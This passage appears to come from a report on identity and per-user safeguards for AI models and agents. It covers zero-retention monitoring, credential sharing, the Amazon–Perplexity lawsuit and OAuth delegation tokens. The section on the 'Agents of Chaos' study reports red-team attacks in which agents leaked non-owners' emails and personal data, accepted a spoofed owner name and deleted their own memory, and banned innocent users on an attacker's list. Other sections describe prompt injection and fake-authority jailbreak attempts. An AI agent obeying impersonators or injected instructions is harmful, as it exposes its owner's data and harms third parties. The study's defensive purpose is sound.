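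OpenAI can still limit an identifier under zero retention if its suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, but a reviewer cannot reread the conversations to check whether the flags were mistakes. Requests that look harmless individually are a greater problem, because they set off no flag and leave no text to compare later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judged each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

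Anthropic responded to the same problem by restricting zero retention. Its *Covered Models* lists six models, all versions of Fable and Mythos, for which the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI instead began testing Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but sees the text only if the customer chooses to share it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two rivals' approaches, which have since become more similar. Anthropic is introducing an option for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves, and in the meantime lets some of them use Fable with zero retention for internal business applications.

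Having the customer store the records seems a reasonable compromise when the customer is a bank watching for a rogue employee. It is less convincing when the customer may itself be the abuser, because OpenAI would have to judge an appeal on evidence that the customer had selected. A 30-day record also may never contain two steps of a project at once if someone sends one step every five weeks. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, but that helps only if a classifier has flagged one of the steps.

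Anthropic keeps the details in a user profile until the developer deletes it, even if the developer has zero retention for prompts. Anthropic may therefore know for years that a particular customer exists without having a record of anything they asked.

### Who is responsible for the users

Contracts, such as OpenAI's business terms, place most of the responsibility for end users on the developer. OpenAI's customers with zero data retention must also make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and must comply with any legal duties to moderate or report content. Anthropic may suspend or end a developer's access for breaches of its terms. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that developers store an ID with every request, warn or suspend repeat offenders, and restrict users to a limited set of prompts where the product allows it. For products that accept uploaded files, OpenAI's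 *Build with child safety in mind* also recommends associating every upload with a user.

This division makes sense because the developer knows how its users signed up and paid, while the provider has seen misuse across many applications and is better at recognising it. But the duties are much easier for a bank to meet than for two people running a free app. A team that small may have no one to investigate a warning within seven days, and an ID check could drive away most of its users. OpenAI's own ID check can't replace one on the app's users, since it covers only the organisation's representative.

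For the most sensitive capabilities, a provider may not want to delegate the vetting. OpenAI forbids organisations with managed workspaces to extend trusted access to customers or third parties, and its cyber contracts tie access to named end-user IDs. An Anthropic profile can record that its holder has been approved for a programme such as cyber work, and Anthropic lets developers on its AWS platform create a link that sends a customer to a verification portal. Anthropic could then itself vet the person who will use the capability, even though that person's account is with someone else.

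### The privacy argument against passing on more

Developers could send real names or ID numbers, which would make it much easier to detect users who open new accounts or move between applications. Avivah Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), has argued that threats from AI misuse call for profiling users. But users of these applications have often never agreed to anything with the model provider. Someone who describes symptoms to a health app may not know which company's model answers, and would have good reason to object if that company received their name as well as their symptoms. Sending both would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

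Hashing protects people less than it may appear to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A developer can prevent this by mixing in a secret, but the secret also prevents a provider from recognising an abuser in two applications. A developer can't fully protect users' privacy while letting the provider recognise abusers across applications, because the provider links innocent people's activity in the same way.

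The personhood credentials proposed by Adler and colleagues would let a developer recognise a returning abuser within one application without learning anyone's name. If the credential instead gave each person a single pseudonym with the model provider, the provider could block an abuser in every application built on its models. It could also link an ordinary person's questions to a tutor, a health app and a legal adviser, and would have a fairly good chance of guessing that person's name from them.

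## AI agents that log in with their user's credentials

A developer who serves many people through one API key can label each person's requests. AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, often reach other services without such a label. When an agent uses its user's own credential, its requests appear to come from the user. Security engineers call this impersonation, even when the user has agreed to it. Impersonation mostly weakens safeguards at the services an agent visits, such as shops, banks and email providers. The model provider faces a separate problem when several people give instructions to one agent, or when an agent runs on a subscription meant for a person.

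### How a service records an agent as its user

Suppose a woman wants an agent to reorder her printer ink, and types her password for the shop's website into the agent's settings. The agent logs in with the password and receives a session token, just as her browser would. The shop records the agent's search, choice of cartridge and order as hers. If the shop asks for a one-time code, she can pass it to the agent, which then continues without her.

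A password is only one of the things she could hand over:

| What the user provides | What the agent can reach | How the user can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Nearly everything in that account | Change the password and end open sessions |
| A browser that is already logged in | Every site where the user is signed in | Log out, or take the browser away from the agent |
| An API key | Whatever the key opens, often with no expiry date | Cancel the key and replace it wherever other software uses it |
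| The user's own account on a computer | Files, programs and any credentials saved there | Move the agent to a separate, restricted account |

An agent that logs in with its user's credentials usually gets much more access than its task requires. If a user gives an agent her email password so it can find a receipt, the agent could also reset her passwords on other services.

When an AI agent logs in to an online shop with its user's credentials, the shop's per-user safeguards treat the agent's actions as the user's. If the agent orders and returns the wrong printer cartridge ten times, a system that detects refund abuse may suspend the user. If the shop has already verified that the user is old enough to buy wine, the agent can buy wine for anyone who gives it instructions.

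### Why users hand over their credentials

In a NIST post on agents published on 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people already commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. They say this is because people want a working agent quickly, and using an existing credential is the fastest way to get one. The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, so it is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it gives no figures.

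Fisher and Galluzzo object mainly to the loss of accountability. Banks and health services need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that someone cannot plausibly deny having made a transaction. If a customer disputes a transfer and blames her agent, the bank can't tell which of them made it, because its records would look the same either way. A dishonest customer could therefore make a transfer herself and blame the agent.

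Agents also make credentials easier to steal. As NIST points out, people leave keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs, and an agent may carry them across many tools. Thieves exploited exposed keys in the Storm-2139 case. An agent may even find a forgotten credential on its own and use it to get around a limit on its access.

An agent that runs under the user's own account on a laptop impersonates the user and has very broad access. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a mistaken command can do to the laptop. But when the agent logs in to a shop from the sandbox, it still appears to the shop to be the customer.

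Employers can give each agent its own identity, tied to the person it works for. But a shop has little control over its customers' software and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that people will keep sharing credentials with agents unless the secure method is also easy. The hospital portals described earlier had the same problem with people sharing credentials with relatives.

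### Approval requests

A common safeguard is to make the agent ask for its user's approval before it does anything important. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit with ordinary logins by sending repeated approval prompts until the victim accepts.

A user who has five minutes a day for approvals can give ten requests 30 seconds each, but 150 requests get only two seconds each, which isn't enough to notice that a payment is going to the wrong person. The service may then treat a careless click as proof that the user agreed. Fisher and Galluzzo mention "flight plans" as one remedy, where the user approves a set of actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the user has to understand the plan, and the agent has to stop if it needs to depart from it.

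Requests for more information can become a way to collect credentials. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, has a function for asking the user for more information partway through a task. Its specification warns against using this function for sensitive information, but a user who is used to answering may type in a password anyway.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

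The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose built-in Assistant can shop for the user. When asked to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (text that identifies a browser) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion, and a similar Californian law.

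Amazon argued that a customer can't let an outside company's agent into a store whose owner has refused it. Perplexity argued that the Assistant works for customers, who are entitled to use their own accounts. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, writing that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, ordering Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

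On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, using Perplexity's tool, is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers in the law's sense, not Perplexity. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

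The court therefore had little need to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. Its ruling also depends on how the Assistant works. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts then before them. The court might rule differently on an agent that logged in from its developer's servers while the customer slept.

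Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place. The lawsuit continues in the district court without the injunction. In an amended complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. New evidence about those servers could reopen the question of who accesses the store.

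### What Amazon can't see

The August ruling concerns laws against intrusion and doesn't require Amazon to allow agents in its store. Constantin reports that Amazon has since blocked Meta's Muse. But a shop can block only the agents it recognises, so an agent that identifies itself is easier to exclude than one that looks like a customer's browser. This gives developers a reason to keep their agents anonymous.

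Suspensions are less accurate when a service can't identify the agent acting through an account. If a faulty update causes one company's agent to place a duplicate order in each of 5,000 customers' accounts, the shop sees 5,000 people who each made an odd purchase. It can refuse refunds or suspend customers, but it can't suspend the software responsible unless it works out that they all use the same agent. This is the reverse of the problem with an application that sends no end-user identifiers, where many people's activity appears under one account.

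Account linking can also group unrelated people by mistake, as it could with students on one university network. Customers who use the same agent may navigate a site in the same order and at the same speed, so a shop looking for a fraudster could mistake them for a coordinated group. If the agent identified itself, the shop would have an innocent explanation for the similarity, but a fraudster could also claim to be using that agent.

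### One agent that takes instructions from several people

An agent may also receive instructions from people other than its owner, for example if the owner adds it to a group chat or lets it answer email. It can then become a confused deputy, a program led to misuse its authority by someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that was allowed to write to a protected folder. A user who could not write to that folder directly asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

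To avoid the problem, a program has to check two permissions. Let *A* be the set of actions that the agent's credentials allow and *R* the set that the person making the request is entitled to ask for. The agent should carry out an action *x* only if

*x* ∈ *A* ∩ *R*,

which means that *x* belongs to both sets. The service the agent visits normally checks only *A*, because it sees the credential but not the conversation that led to the request. The check on *R* is left to the agent. If the agent relies on a language model to make that check, it must judge from messages who is speaking and what they may ask for. An outsider can write those messages, or hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

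### The Agents of Chaos study

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents handle such requests. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and other software. Four agents used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to Discord, and could run commands without restrictions on its tools. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

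The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. They listed and transferred files, ran commands and disclosed emails. One researcher invented an urgent problem and asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but sent the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. The researchers had made up the owner and his data for the test.

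Impersonating the owner worked only in some settings. A researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the AI agent Ash's owner. In the channel where he and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but this is harder to apply when an agent also receives messages through services without a reliable ID.

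One attack used a per-user safeguard, removal from a Discord server, against innocent people. A researcher persuaded the AI agent Ash to adopt a written "constitution" for its server, stored in an online file that he could still edit. He later added a list of supposedly banned members and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed several people, including other researchers. Discord allowed the removals because Ash's account had permission to make them.

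The agents also resisted some attacks, refusing instructions hidden in an image or in encoded text and rejecting messages that merely claimed to come from a system administrator. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, so they did not estimate their frequency. They also gave the agents unusually broad powers, and newer models may judge such requests better. But even a better model can't verify someone's identity from a name that anyone can type. The software around it could instead check a permanent ID without relying on the model's judgment.

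### Whose record a shared agent affects

Requests that other people make through an agent also count towards its owner's record at the model provider. One of the researchers tried more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake authority tags and role-play to obtain restricted technical information. The agent refused every time, but if the provider had flagged each attempt under the hypothetical three-flag rule, it would have suspended the owner, who had asked for nothing harmful.

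Outsiders can use up the owner's usage allowance too. At a researcher's request, two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a small amount for a commercial service, but nobody had set an end to the conversation. A usage limit would eventually have stopped it, but would also have stopped the owner's own work.

The risk is greater if the owner belongs to a trusted access programme. An approved security researcher who connected a cyber model to a team's group chat would extend its relaxed safeguards to everyone in the chat. A hardware key would not prevent this, just as it does not stop an insider who willingly shares access.

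### Subscription logins in other companies' agents

An agent can also use its owner's login with the model provider. A Claude subscription has a fixed monthly price, while the API charges per token, so OpenClaw users had a reason to run their agents on subscriptions. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering this use under its Pro and Max plans. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that subscribers could still use Claude with such tools if they paid for an API key or for "extra usage". The Next Web (2026) reported increases of up to 50 times the previous cost for some users.

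Anthropic soon softened this position. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that paid plans would again cover outside agents, through a separate monthly credit. Anthropic paused this change on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that use through third-party apps "still draw[s] from your subscription limits" for now. In October the company added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, but did not change how it treats subscription logins.

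The rules for developers are stricter. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids them from offering a Claude.ai login in their products, routing requests through users' Free, Pro, Max or Ultra credentials, or collecting and storing those credentials. Developers are supposed to use API keys instead. A company may host Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in through Anthropic's login process.

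These statements leave it somewhat unclear whether a subscriber may have an outside agent run Claude Code on her own computer. OpenClaw's documentation says that Anthropic staff told the project this use was allowed again, but Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without notice. The ban on collecting credentials is easier to justify on safety grounds. If a developer held thousands of subscribers' session tokens, they would be worth stealing, because anyone holding a token can use it. The developer could also forward strangers' requests through them, as a relay does.

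Usage limits are the safeguard most directly affected. Anthropic says its advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, or 48 times a day, even if its owner types nothing. Cost and capacity appear to be Anthropic's main concern, but this regular activity also makes account sharing harder to detect. Activity at all hours is one sign that several people are using an account, and a single subscriber with a busy agent now produces it too.

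## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

When an agent logs in as its user, a service can't tell the two apart. A delegation token names both the user who gave authority and the agent that received it, and limits what the agent may do. Most designs for such tokens build on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their account at another company.

### How OAuth replaces a shared password

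Suppose Maya wants a travel app to copy her flights from an airline's website. If she gave the app her airline password, it could also cancel her flights. With OAuth, the app sends her to the airline's login page, where she signs in, sees what the app is asking for, and approves it. The airline's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, then gives the app an access token that works only for her itinerary. The app never sees her password, and she can withdraw its access without changing the password.

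*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user is offline. This makes OAuth a natural starting point for agents, which may work for hours without their user.

A token with narrow permissions can still hide the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another through impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the service treats the program's requests as hers, even if the token is valid for only one task and one minute. In delegation, the new token also names the program acting for her. The standard lets the authorisation server choose which kind to issue, so a company can follow it and still use tokens that don't identify its agents.

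### A calendar token that lasts an hour

Maya now asks a scheduling agent to find her a free afternoon. She signs in to her calendar company and allows the agent to read her calendar, which gives it a first token that represents her. The agent also has a credential of its own. At 14:00 it sends both to the authorisation server and asks for permission to read the calendar. This is called an on-behalf-of exchange. The server checks the two credentials and whether its policy lets this agent act for Maya, then issues a new token with these fields (the values are invented):

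| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The calendar company's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | Maya's account | Who gave the authority |
| `act` | Scheduling agent 17 | Who is using it |
| `aud` | The calendar service | Where the token works |
| `scope` | `calendar.read` | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | 15:00 | When the token stops working |

The server signs the token, so nobody can alter a field without making the signature invalid. When the agent asks for Tuesday's appointments, the calendar service checks that the token has a valid signature, has not expired, is meant for this service, and allows reading. It can also check whether it has blocked agent 17. If the checks pass, it returns the appointments and records that agent 17 read them for Maya.

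If the agent tries to delete a meeting, the service refuses because the token only allows reading. The service can record the attempt against the agent without restricting Maya. If the agent requests too much access at the start, such as her calendar, email and files in one token, the authorisation server can refuse with an error or grant less, but it must then state what it granted. However, the scope does not control what the agent does with information it is allowed to read. If a meeting invitation contains hidden instructions to send Maya's appointments to a stranger, the agent may obey them through another channel.

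The token stops working at 15:00, and the agent then has to repeat the exchange, which requires a valid token from Maya. Some servers also issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens by itself. Jones and colleagues say that servers will typically not issue a refresh token in an exchange, but can do so for work that continues after the user has left. If the refresh token lasts for months, the agent can keep its access for months, even if each access token lasts only an hour.

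Stopping the agent early is harder. Suppose Maya changes her mind at 14:20. If the calendar service checks the token with the authorisation server on every request, the agent loses access at once. If the service checks only the signature and expiry time, the token works for another 40 minutes, enough for 2,400 requests at one per second. Cancelling the first token, which represents Maya, may not help. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and each company decides whether a cancellation carries over.

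*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, ed., 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls revocation "largely unsolved". The paper describes a system in which companies alert one another when someone withdraws access. It also suggests limiting how many operations a token allows, as well as how long it lasts. If Maya's token allowed 50 requests, no more than 50 could go through, even if her cancellation took effect late. If the token worked at several services, they would have to keep a shared count.

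### Making a copied token useless

The calendar token is a bearer credential, so a thief who finds it in a log file can use it until it expires. Proof of possession prevents this by tying the token to a secret key. The usual method for OAuth is DPoP, a standard that Fett, Campbell and colleagues published in 2023 as *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*.

The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it asks for a token, it signs a short message with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. The agent signs a new message, called a proof, for every request. The proof covers the web address, the type of request (such as reading or deleting), the time, a unique number, and a hash of the token. The calendar service checks that the proof is recent, matches the request, and uses the key tied to the token.

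A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof. One who also copies a proof can use it only for the same type of request to the same address, and only while the service accepts it as recent. A service that records each proof's unique number can reject a reused proof even within that time.

Proof-of-possession does not help if the attacker can run code inside the agent's program, because the attacker can then make the program sign anything. Fett and colleagues consider this attack outside the scope of their standard. The attacker could also sign proofs with future times and take them away to use later. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

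WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request, and that a security standard for open banking accepts it as one of two ways to protect tokens from theft. The Model Context Protocol recommends tokens with this kind of protection but doesn't require them. The protection doesn't prevent sharing, because the person who runs an agent can still let a friend send requests through it, or give the friend its private key if the key is stored where they can copy it.

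### Proposals from researchers, OpenID and NIST

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed spreading the information about a delegation over three tokens:

- The user ID token identifies the user. Many websites already use such tokens to let people log in with an account from another company.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its maker, abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn permission.

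In the calendar example, the authorisation server signed everything. Here the user signs the delegation token herself, which gives a service direct evidence that she approved this agent. Any service that trusts the issuer of her user ID can check all three.

The description of the agent can be useful even when there is no abuse. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

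Someone still has to write the permissions, and most people would rather give an instruction in plain words, such as "use the project folders but not the financial ones", than write a formal rule. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into a rule, the user check it, and conventional software enforce it. Hidden instructions in a document might then mislead the agent but could not give it access to another folder. The researchers prefer rules about resources, such as files and websites, to rules about tasks, because software can easily check whether an agent has opened a folder but not whether it is still "drafting a report". The translation is the weak point, because a user may approve a faulty rule without noticing. The researchers leave it to future work to measure how often models mistranslate instructions.

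The OpenID Foundation's paper followed in October 2025. South and the other contributors think existing versions of OAuth work well when a company's agent uses the company's own tools and everyone logs in through one system. They find much weaker support for agents that work across several companies, continue for days without their user, or serve several people at once.

One of their examples is a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can see salaries because its owner can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. If *R*₁ is the information that the first member may see, *R*₂ the second, and so on, the agent should post only what belongs to

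*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ,

the information that all *n* members may see. A token with only the finance chief in its `sub` field doesn't tell a service who else will read the answer. According to the paper, no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It consists mostly of questions, including how an agent should prove its authority, how to link its identity to a person's, and how to keep reliable records of what it did. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so it would help employers long before it helped online shops.

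NIST published the paper as a draft and took comments until 2 April. Its authors planned to use the responses to decide on a project that would build a working example in NIST's laboratories and produce a practical guide. Two of them, Fisher and Galluzzo, also wrote the August post on people who share credentials with agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, that the concept paper gives organisations nothing to implement yet.

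### When one agent delegates to another

Maya's scheduling agent might pass part of its job to a second agent that specialises in flights. The second agent needs some of the first one's authority, but it should never have more. If *S*ᵢ is the set of permissions at step *i* of the chain and *t*ᵢ is the time they expire, each further step should satisfy

*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *t*ᵢ.

Engineers call this scope attenuation. The scheduling agent, which can read the whole calendar until 15:00, could let the flight agent see only which hours are free on Tuesday, and only until 14:30. The flight agent could not then show a third agent the titles of Maya's meetings, because it can't see them itself.

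There are two main ways to narrow a token. The agent can return to the authorisation server and exchange its token for a weaker one, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at every step. Or it can weaken the token itself, if the token is of a suitable type. Macaroons, a type that South's OpenID paper mentions, use a chain of codes for this. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, token's name), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An agent that wants to add a restriction *c*₁ computes

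*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The next agent can add a restriction *c*₂ in the same way. It can't remove *c*₁, because it would need *s*₀. A service that knows *K* can recompute the whole chain and reject a token from which someone has deleted a restriction. The agents don't have to contact the issuer, but the issuer therefore doesn't know which weaker tokens exist, and this makes them difficult to cancel.

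The token-exchange standard can record earlier agents. When the flight agent acts for Maya, its name goes in the `act` field, and the scheduling agent's name goes in a second `act` field inside the first. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that these earlier names are "informational only". A service that follows the standard bases access decisions on the user and the current agent. If the calendar service banned the scheduling agent after issuing the token, that agent could keep working through the flight agent, even though the token still named it.

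This rule is sensible because the standard does not define how to preserve or check the path from one exchange to the next. A poorly designed authorisation server might combine a user's token from one task with an agent's token from another and record a delegation that never happened. Refusing access because of an unreliable history could block the wrong agent.

Several drafts from 2026 propose ways to make the history reliable. In the June version of their draft, Prasad and colleagues define six kinds of chain. Some show a service every agent involved, while others show only a selection or the current agent. Showing fewer agents helps companies keep their suppliers private, but gives the service less information for investigating an incident. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the `act` field, which different kinds of token do not yet use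 consistently. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions, including those for evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps.

All three are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which lapses after about six months unless its authors renew it. The June version by Prasad and colleagues is due to expire on 17 December 2026.

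Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no protocol in use can prove which person authorised an action three or four delegations later. They suggest that each agent sign a record of the party that instructed it and the agent it instructs next. Signatures alone would not show that authority had narrowed at every step, because companies describe permissions differently. A computer can't check that "view schedule" at one company is narrower than `calendar.read` at another unless someone has defined how the two relate.

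### Checking the chain at every request

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system that avoids some of these problems. Instead of fixing an agent's permissions in a token, it checks a central, constantly updated record of who has delegated what to whom whenever the agent tries to do something. The agent gets access only if three conditions hold: a person has permission to use the resource, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, the system never grants an agent access when any of these conditions is unmet.

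If a user named Bob lets an agent read a folder for an hour, the agent loses access when the hour ends or when someone closes its session. Any agents that received access through the first agent also lose it when the hour ends, unless they have another valid chain of delegation. Closing the first agent's session does not affect them, because the system checks each agent's own session. Bob could also limit how many times his authority may be passed on, and a limit of zero would forbid any further delegation.

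The two researchers measured how much time and memory these checks used in simulated permission systems modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with and without the delegation records. They ran 1,000 operations in each test on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the largest test, with about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with delegation and 5.3 without. The mean time rose more, to 2.2 times the mean without delegation, because a minority of checks became much slower. Recording a new delegation took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, depending on the test, and memory use rose by at most 20%.

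The slowdown therefore seems unlikely to stop a company from checking every request. The comparison may exaggerate the slowdown, because a fifth of the operations in the tests with delegation recorded new relations, while the other tests consisted only of checks. But the data were artificial and the chains were short, with at most two further steps after the first agent. The tests also did not measure how well the system withstands an attacker.

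The proof holds only if every action passes through the check, and the design assumes a central system that all the agents can reach and trust. An employer can arrange this for its own staff. It would be much harder to arrange among Maya's calendar company, an airline and a flight agent run by a stranger, because none of them has a reason to let another keep the record.

### What the tokens add to per-user safeguards

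Delegation tokens would solve the problem of the faulty shopping agent that placed a duplicate order in each of 5,000 customers' accounts. If the shop counts errors by the `act` field, which names the agent, instead of the `sub` field, which names the customer, it finds one agent with 5,000 errors rather than 5,000 customers with one odd order each. It can then block that agent and refund the customers without suspending anyone. A customer whose agent misbehaves can also revoke its access without changing her password or disturbing her other agents.

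The tokens are less conclusive in a dispute over money. If a customer blames her agent for a transfer, the token shows the bank that the agent made it, but not whether she told it to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South's OpenID paper describes, adds signed records of the user's instructions, one kind for her general request and another for her approval of a particular purchase. A signed approval of the exact purchase would settle most disputes, but if she had signed only a general request, such as "buy me a cheap flight", the parties could still disagree about whether the purchase matched it.

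No delegation token shows who is at the keyboard. The authorisation server fills in the `sub` field from the account that logged in, so if Maya's brother starts the agent on her laptop, the token names Maya. A girl who uses her father's account can send out an agent with his name and verified age. South and colleagues suggest linking delegation to a verified human identity, such as a personhood credential, but people can lend those too. The token's signature would be valid in each case, and a service that relied on it might become more confident about the wrong person.

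The tokens also can't stop a user who wants to help an abuser. A security researcher approved for a restricted cyber model could authorise an agent run by someone the provider had rejected. The researcher's login, the agent's key and the signed permission would all be genuine. If the provider accepted only agents it had vetted, the researcher could still pass the abuser's requests to one of them. If the token expired after an hour, the researcher would at least have to keep cooperating, just as someone who rents out an account has to keep cooperating to pass random selfie checks.

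Such an arrangement may be easier to discover, though. If 300 accounts authorise the same obscure agent, the provider has a much better reason to link them than if they shared a network address. The abuser could respond by registering a separate agent for each account. South's OpenID paper warns that the Model Context Protocol's open registration system lets anyone create such identities without linking them to a responsible person or company. Someone whose agent is banned can return with a new one, just as a banned user can open a new account.

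Agents can also share an identity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent with the same credential. Tying the credential to particular hardware makes this harder but not impossible. If hidden instructions take over an agent halfway through a task, its credential remains valid. The `act` field has the same basic weakness as an account name because it identifies the key used but not who or what was in control.

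An agent that operates a website through the user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, doesn't request a token because it can use the session the user has already opened. South's paper describes this as a significant gap because such agents bypass API controls. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let the company behind an agent sign its web requests so that sites could recognise them. The signature would identify the company but wouldn't show what the user has permitted, and the system would work only for companies that want to be recognised.

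### Obstacles to adoption

Most organisations still use simpler credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Respondents were 82% confident that they could govern their agents but actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. Gravitee has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are consistent with NIST's observation that people use whatever credential they already have.

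Companies that want delegation tokens have few common formats to choose from. According to WorkOS, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a service see that a request comes from an agent, but it is specific to Microsoft. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a version that any company could use. A program names the agent when it asks for the user's consent, and the agent must authenticate itself before it gets a token. The draft expired in February 2026. If each vendor develops its own system instead, an agent may need a separate identity for every service, with different security flaws in each.

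Another objection is that the tokens make more work for users. South and colleagues compare authorising an agent at many services to setting up a new email program, where people have to log in to one account after another. The agent could skip these logins by presenting its delegation token directly, but then a service would have less assurance that the permission was still current.

Approval requests multiply as well. In an example from South's OpenID paper, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks, and the agent performs hundreds of operations within seconds. The paper proposes that the analyst set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and that the agent ask for approval only to exceed them. The request can go to the analyst's phone while the agent continues with other work. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep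 up even then. Whether they could depends on how rare the exceptions are and how many agents each person runs.

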